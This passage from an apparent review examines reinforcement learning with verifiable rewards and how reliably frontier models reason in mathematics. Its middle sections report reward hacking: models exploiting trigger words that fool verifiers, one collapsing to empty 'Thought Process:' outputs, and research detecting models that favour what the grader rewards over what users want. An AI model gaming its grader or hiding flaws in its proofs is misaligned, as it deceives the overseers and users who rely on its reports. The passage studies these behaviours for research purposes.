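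Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLogic*, used Lean to reward separate parts of a response. Each problem gives facts and rules in English and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The model also receives the premises and the statement in Lean. It writes three sections before giving its answer. The first argues that the statement is true and includes a Lean proof, the second does the same for the statement's negation, and the third explains why the premises might not settle the question.

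Ordinary GRPO would multiply every token in this response by the same advantage. VeriLogic calculates an additional advantage for each section, based on whether its conclusion is correct, whether Lean accepts its proof (for the first two sections), and whether it agrees with the rest of the response. A token in section r gets

$$A = A_{\text{response}} + \lambda A_r$$

where λ sets the weight of the section's own advantage. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the response has the right answer, with an advantage of +0.6. If a section has a failed proof and an advantage of −1.6, its tokens get −0.2, so training makes them less likely even though the answer was right.

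The average accuracy of Qwen3-8B on six sets of logic problems increased as the researchers added parts of the method:

| Version | Right answers, per cent |
|---|---|
| English premises only, no training | 80.70 |
| Premises also in Lean, no training | 90.00 |
| Premises in Lean, random rewards | 91.94 |
| Premises in Lean, ordinary GRPO | 92.70 |
| Premises in Lean, section rewards | 93.67 |
| Section rewards plus repair of failed proofs | 96.53 |

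The largest gain came from supplying the premises in Lean, before any training. Rewarding sections separately improved on ordinary GRPO by only one point, and random rewards did almost as well as rewards for correct answers. The section rewards still affected what the model learned, because swapping the advantages of the first two sections reduced accuracy to 72.75 per cent. In the last version, the model received Lean's error messages and could revise each proof up to three times, which raised the share of proofs that Lean accepted from 42.3 to 76.4 per cent.

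These figures measure answers, so they don't show how often the reasoning was valid. The earlier ProverQA comparison is better evidence of that. Lean also can't check VeriLogic's third section, which explains why a question is undecided, because failing to find a proof doesn't establish that none exists. That explanation therefore earns no credit from the proof checker.

### Rewarding individual steps

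Formal checking is the latest form of process reward. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared rewarding steps with rewarding answers on mathematical word problems. According to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026), training on answers required fewer labels but often produced unreliable reasoning, while training on steps greatly reduced reasoning errors. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, which contains about 800,000 human judgements of single steps. A process reward model trained on such labels can score the steps of new solutions automatically. However, *Checking the Checkers* reports that about 20 per cent of the labels in PRM800K are wrong.

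Palandye and colleagues made a similar comparison with GRPO and a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Their process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for writing far too many steps. They tested accuracy on all 1,319 test questions of GSM8K and judged the validity of the reasoning on 45 of them:

| Reward | Right answers, per cent | Valid reasoning, per cent |
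|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.75 | 40 |
| Steps only | 63.73 | 22 |
| 90 per cent steps, 10 per cent answer | 61.10 | 60 |
| 10 per cent steps, 90 per cent answer | 49.30 | not reported |

According to the paper's summary, rewarding only steps improved their validity, but its results show the opposite. The model trained this way got the most answers right but had the lowest share of valid reasoning. It wrote long chains that repeated steps or contradicted themselves. Such a chain can still earn much of the reward, because the program compares calculations with a reference and doesn't check whether one follows from another. With only 45 questions, the difference between 10 and 18 valid chains could also be partly due to chance.

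A process reward therefore favours valid reasoning only if it tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones. Otherwise it can reward invalid steps, and if it compares steps with a reference solution, it can penalise a valid solution that takes a different route. The step-checked reward on ProverQA avoided both problems by testing each inference separately.

Style can mislead process reward models. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model using GRPO and rewards from a process reward model. When they rephrased the trained model's responses, 43 per cent of the gain in reward disappeared, although rephrasing an argument shouldn't affect its validity. In another experiment, researchers used a process reward model to score whole responses, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71 to 31 per cent. It was safer to use the process reward model only when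 every response in a group had the wrong answer, because the outcome reward then gave no training signal.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

*Checking the Checkers* reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the type of error matters more than how often it occurs. Models can tolerate many random errors. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was trained with the rewards reversed for 40 per cent of the questions, which gives a Youden's index of 0.2. Its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 5 to 72 per cent, compared with 76 per cent when all the rewards were correct. With half the rewards reversed, the index is zero and the model learned nothing. Tolerance also depends on the model, as Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with only 30 per cent of the rewards reversed.

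Verifier errors are far more dangerous when they depend on something the model can write. In one set of arithmetic tasks, the verifier accepted wrong answers if the response contained a particular feature. When the feature was the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under a correct verifier. When it was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving at 64.3 per cent. A feature that triggered the error only half the time didn't become more common. The damage depends on how much a feature raises the reward and how often the model already produces it.

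Similar weaknesses occur without anyone planting them. One language model used as a judge tended to approve responses that opened like a careful argument. After another model was trained with this judge's verdicts as its reward, 94 per cent of that model's outputs consisted only of the words "Thought Process:", which the judge rewarded although they contained no reasoning.

A verifier's good result before training gives little protection, because training changes the model's output. One study in the review tested a verifier that had no reference answers. It rejected 68 per cent of the wrong responses from weak models but only 17 per cent of those from strong models. The comparison didn't involve training against the verifier, but it suggests that errors become harder to detect as models improve.

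The available defences mostly address one weakness at a time. In the arithmetic tasks, replacing the faulty verifier with a perfect one at every tenth step kept accuracy from levelling off permanently. To prevent a complete collapse, the researchers had to use the perfect one at every second step, and the model still produced the feature that the faulty verifier rewarded. Training a judge to reject known tricks also helped, but a new search found others that worked. The review therefore recommends measuring a verifier's errors on the output of the model being trained, at the start and end of training.

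### Learning the task or the grader

Even a model that writes valid proofs throughout training may have learned to work out what its grader rewards and provide it, rather than to reason validly. Both approaches produce the same text as long as the grader rewards validity and detects every error.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) describes a way to identify reward-seekers, which are models that optimise for what they believe the grader rewards. A reward-seeker's behaviour should change when that belief changes. But if a model starts writing Python loops in one of two equivalent ways after coming to believe that its grader prefers it, the model isn't necessarily a reward-seeker, because it may have inferred that the user prefers it too. The researchers therefore fine-tune the model on invented documents that give the grader and the user different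 preferences, for instance that the grader prefers one way of writing the loop and the user prefers the other.

The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often. This is more direct evidence of reward-seeking than finding that a model has exploited a faulty test, since the model may have learned to do that only on that kind of test. But the evidence comes from one run, and the team gave the model the preferences artificially. It also doesn't show that the model's reasoning was invalid, because a reward-seeker benefits from reasoning well when its grader can recognise good reasoning.

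More varied training could strengthen a model's tendency to work out what the grader rewards, because this strategy works on many kinds of task. If 1,000 updates cover ten kinds of task equally, about 100 of them can reinforce a trick that works on only one kind, while all 1,000 can reinforce the habit of working out what the grader rewards.

Varied training is also the usual remedy for shortcuts, and it should favour valid inference, which works on many kinds of problem too. Reasoning validly and trying to please the grader lead to different answers only where graders make mistakes. If each grader has a different weakness, a model has to identify its grader before it can exploit the weakness, while valid reasoning earns a reward from most of them. If all the graders approve of confident proofs that hide a gap, hiding gaps also works across many problems. To test for this with Højmark and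 colleagues' method, researchers could lead a model to believe that its grader overlooks gaps but its users want to know about them, then give it a theorem it can only partly prove and see whether it mentions the missing step.

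## How reliable is the reasoning of the strongest models?

Most of the experiments on rewards, shortcuts and unused steps tested models with a few billion weights, and some of those models are now several years old. The strongest models are far larger, and their developers publish little about how they are trained. The best public evidence about how well these models reason comes from mathematics, where experts or programs can judge a finished proof.

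This evidence bears on three properties. Capability is the ability to find correct proofs, even if the model also produces wrong ones. Reliability is the share of its proofs that are correct. Self-knowledge is the ability to tell its correct proofs from its wrong ones. Suppose a model offers a proof for each of 1,000 open problems, and 100 of the proofs are correct. Solving 100 open problems would show extraordinary capability, but the model's reliability is only 10 per cent. If it marks 90 of its proofs as certain and 85 of those are correct, its self-knowledge is good, and a reader who ignores the other 910 will rarely accept a wrong proof. If it marks all 1,000 as certain, readers have to identify the 100 correct proofs themselves.

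### From failed olympiad proofs to gold medals

By early 2025, leading models did well in competitions that ask only for a final number. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models could also write proofs. They gave several models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad soon after the contest and had experts grade the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25 per cent, and every other model scored below 5 per cent.

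Some of the mistakes looked like by-products of rewarding models for correct final answers. Models put final answers in boxes although the problems required proofs. One model correctly worked out that the solution to a problem was every even number, but then gave a single integer as its answer. The models also consistently presented their flawed solutions as complete. When the researchers replaced the human graders with two language models, the scores were up to 20 times too high.

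Four months later, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 points on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Both solved five of the six problems in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit. The competition's own graders marked DeepMind's solutions, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. Publicly available models were still well behind. Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 13 points on the same problems, too few for a bronze medal.

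A competition is a fairer test of reliability than proving a famous theorem, because the contestants can't choose the problems. But six problems are a small sample. Five successes out of six give a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate of about 36 to more than 99 per cent.

### The proofs of 2026

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine reports that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved it "in one shot" in May 2026. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, dismissed the suggestion that the proof checker Lean might have verified the model's work as it reasoned, saying that humans don't use Lean when they reason. OpenAI released a summary of the chain of thought, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model, but not the original text. A model can evidently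 produce a long, original and correct argument without a proof checker to guide it, but this result doesn't show how often the same model's long arguments were wrong.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where the zeta function equals zero. These zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) reported that a staff member told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 per cent of the zeros are where the hypothesis puts them, and Claude raised this minimum to 67.2 per cent. Two mathematicians at Anthropic validated the paper, two outside experts examined it, and Claude also wrote a version that a program could check. Anthropic did not expect these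 techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the company had put its results fully into Lean. Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had described progress he had made with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, on an approach that two other mathematicians had started. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that on 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result than OpenAI's.

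On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. His account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), credits both of them with a large share of the work. Alpöge set the direction. He wanted to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he identified the corresponding setting for the real problem. But he writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". For example, for a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested chaining together √X copies of a construction called a theta lift, a length that Alpöge thought would astonish other mathematicians. His timeline covers less than six weeks, starting with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October.

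The proof is a Lean library of 17 million lines. It was unusually easy to confirm that its formal theorem matches the Riemann Hypothesis, because Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, already included a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools found this statement identical to Alpöge's theorem. Dozens of people compiled the proof, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted it. Two of these checkers have formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the results for all 175,187 modules. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, but the verdicts came from the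 checkers.

People have checked the proof much more thoroughly than they have understood it. Alpöge also tried to produce a version for human readers, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages. He called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*).

The invariant subspace problem had a much shorter solution. The question was whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space must map some smaller closed subspace, other than the zero point alone, into itself. A linear operator is a rule for moving the points of a space. On 2 December, Anthropic published a counterexample, so the answer is no. *5 страниц против столетия исследования* (Antipov, 2026) contrasts the paper's five pages with a century of research. An internal Claude model produced the argument, and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it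 and improved the presentation. People therefore contributed less to this proof than to the one in November.

*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports an outside check in which the auditors rebuilt the 3,753-line formal proof and three separate checkers accepted it. To confirm that the tests could fail, the auditors deleted the word "closed" from the theorem, which makes it false, and Lean rejected the proof. In 2023, two mathematicians had each posted a paper claiming the opposite result, that every operator the problem covers does have an invariant subspace. One of them, Per Enflo, had constructed a famous counterexample for a wider class of spaces in the 1980s. Experts can also be wrong about long proofs, and the formal check settled a three-year-old disagreement.

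### Why a famous proof establishes only capability

With a strict checker, an unreliable model can produce a completely reliable proof, as long as it occasionally gets each step right. Lean reports a faulty step, and the model can retry it until it passes, so the finished library contains only steps that passed. A proof of 17 million lines therefore can't be evidence that a model rarely makes mistakes. Without retries, even if independent errors affected only one line in a million, a library that long would have about a one in 24 million chance of containing no errors.

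Selection has a similar effect on lists of solved problems. On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of papers by an internal model at once. The Straits Times' *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'* (2026) singles out a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement than the one Alpöge and Claude proved in November. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) reports that the release covered 372 problems, roughly 9 per cent of the 4,000 or so that OpenAI had given the model. OpenAI described 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases.

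The model's reliability depends on what it wrote about the other 3,600 or so. If it reported finding nothing, nearly all the proofs it offered were correct. If it confidently offered a false proof for half of them, and people or programs then threw these away, only about 17 per cent of its proofs were correct. The published list would look the same in both cases. OpenAI included the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs, too few to show which happened.

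Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company found errors in three of the manuscripts within 24 hours. Leech and colleagues counted another 14 that needed repairs by 10 October and point out that repairs are normal in research mathematics. They also report that 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean proof, so about 216 did not. If all 17 known errors concerned different problems in this group, they affected 8 per cent of it. This is a minimum, because readers had had only four days to check 722 manuscripts. The figure also covers only results that OpenAI chose to publish.

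Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI published Lean-verified proofs of VP ≠ VNP within a few hours of each other. Both proofs concern the permanent, a sum of products of the entries in a table of numbers, and establish that no method can calculate it in polynomial time as the table grows. Because two companies reached the same result, one lucky run can't explain it. The proofs are evidence of what the models can do, but they don't show how reliably the models reason, because neither company reported how many other conjectures its model had failed to prove, or had proved incorrectly, that week.

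### A simple algorithm and a long list of moves

Another kind of test makes easy problems longer. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four puzzles. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, the shortest solution has 2ᴺ − 1 moves, and a short algorithm generates all of them.

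The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero above a certain puzzle size. Near that size, they also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt hardly helped. Reasoning models did better than versions that answered directly on medium-sized puzzles, but the direct versions did at least as well on the smallest ones.

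One reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025), argued that the Apple test confused reasoning with the ability to write out a long answer, because a complete list of moves for a large tower exceeds a model's maximum output. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves, models could write one for 15 disks. The reply also objected to the scoring of river crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people have to cross in a small boat without breaking certain rules. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the Apple researchers counted the models' failure to solve it as an error.

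The second objection is correct, but it doesn't explain why the models also failed with three pairs, which is solvable. The first depends on the size of the tower. If a move takes 10 tokens and a model makes each move correctly with a probability of 99.9 per cent, the figures are:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Chance of a perfect list, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77 |
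| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 0 |

The models could write up to 64,000 tokens, which is too few for 15 disks but enough for 8 or 10, where they were already failing. The last column suggests another explanation. Even a model that knew the algorithm and applied it almost perfectly would go from nearly always right to nearly always wrong over a few extra disks, because each disk doubles the number of moves. So the score can collapse suddenly without the model's reasoning suddenly getting worse. But this doesn't explain why the chains of thought got shorter.

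*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with these objections in mind. Models easily solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when the researchers used only solvable versions. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still failed at around eight disks, even when they could work in stages so that no single response had to be long. The Apple paper was therefore wrong about the river crossings but largely right about the Tower of Hanoi, at least for the models of mid-2025.

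Bubeck told Quanta that the Apple results were "wrong" and came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He said, "Modern models starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue." He gave no figures, but said it would be interesting to revisit the results. His claim is believable given what OpenAI's models have since proved, but proving an open conjecture doesn't test whether a model can carry out 1,023 routine moves without a mistake.

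Kambhampati interprets the same progress differently. He says that the Apple team found the models' "inference horizon", the number of steps that their training allows them to follow, and that newer models have extended it, usually without learning the algorithm. If a model has learned the algorithm, its error rate per move should stay about the same as the towers grow. If it has only a longer horizon, the error rate should rise sharply somewhere beyond the lengths it trained on. A rerun could test this by recording the position of the first wrong move in each response, because the overall score can't distinguish the two cases.

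Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose group obtained results similar to Apple's, wants a system that can "apply an algorithm reliably" and cares less about whether this is called reasoning. By that standard, writing and running a program is a good way to solve the Tower of Hanoi, but it doesn't help with arguments that nobody knows how to turn into a program.

### Knowing which proofs are right

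Experts can measure reliability directly by grading every proof a model writes for a fixed set of problems. In Gonzalez and colleagues' study of university mathematics, experts passed 86 per cent of the proofs by the best model, Gemini 3.0 Pro. One year earlier, the olympiad graders had given most models less than 5 per cent, though the problems differ too much for an exact comparison. Models have improved since the university study, so the best current figure for university problems is probably higher. But even at 86 per cent, about one proof in seven had a serious flaw, and readers have to check the proofs themselves to find the flawed ones.

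Whether a model can do this for the reader depends on how well it judges proofs and on how many of them are sound in the first place. Let s be the share of sound proofs, and let ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ again be the judge's rates of false positives and false negatives. Among the proofs that the judge accepts, the share that are sound is

$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{s\,(1-\rho^{-})}{s\,(1-\rho^{-}) + (1-s)\,\rho^{+}}$$

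GPT-5.2 Pro, the best judge in the same study, accepted 38 per cent of the flawed proofs and rejected 9 per cent of the sound ones. If a model checked its own work equally well and 86 per cent of its proofs were sound, 94 per cent of the proofs it approved would be sound. On open problems, where perhaps 10 per cent of its attempts might be sound, the figure would be only 21 per cent. This level of accuracy in judging proofs is therefore adequate for coursework but close to useless for research. The real figures could be lower, because a model that misses a gap while writing a proof may well miss it again while checking. They could also be higher, if the errors in attempts at open problems are easier to see.

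A model might also use consistency to recognise its correct answers. In Kalai and colleagues' test, which asked each factual question twice, Gemini 3 Pro's scores imply that about 28 per cent of its answers were wrong. When its two answers agreed, about 13 per cent were still wrong. Keeping only the answers that agreed would remove more than half the errors, but the model repeated some mistakes, just as trained models in Yang's experiments kept returning to the same wrong answer.

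Models' estimates of their own abilities can also be wrong. Mowshowitz describes a forecast in which Claude put the chance of an effort like Alpöge's succeeding within 40 days at 0.05 per cent, and called any estimate above 0.5 per cent badly miscalibrated. Human forecasters also did poorly, with those on Metaculus still expecting a proof around 2035 shortly before the announcement. A single forecast can't show that a model is miscalibrated, since about one in 2,000 events given a 0.05 per cent chance should happen. But it does show that a model's low estimate of its chances is not a safe guide to its capability, which matters to anyone using such estimates to judge what a model might do next.

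A model's self-knowledge matters most where no program can check the result. Most arguments in law, medicine or politics have no equivalent of Lean, and even in mathematics more than half of OpenAI's October results came without a complete formal proof. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta that people want the right answer "for the right reason" so that they can also trust a system outside verifiable domains. Her group had found that reasoning models could pass a test of visual analogies with surface-level shortcuts.

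OpenAI could use material it presumably already has to measure how often the model's proofs are correct and how well the model's confidence predicts their correctness. For each of the 4,000 problems, it would have to publish whether the model offered a proof, how confident the model was, and whether the proof was correct. Experts would need to grade only a random sample of the proofs without Lean certificates, including unreleased ones.
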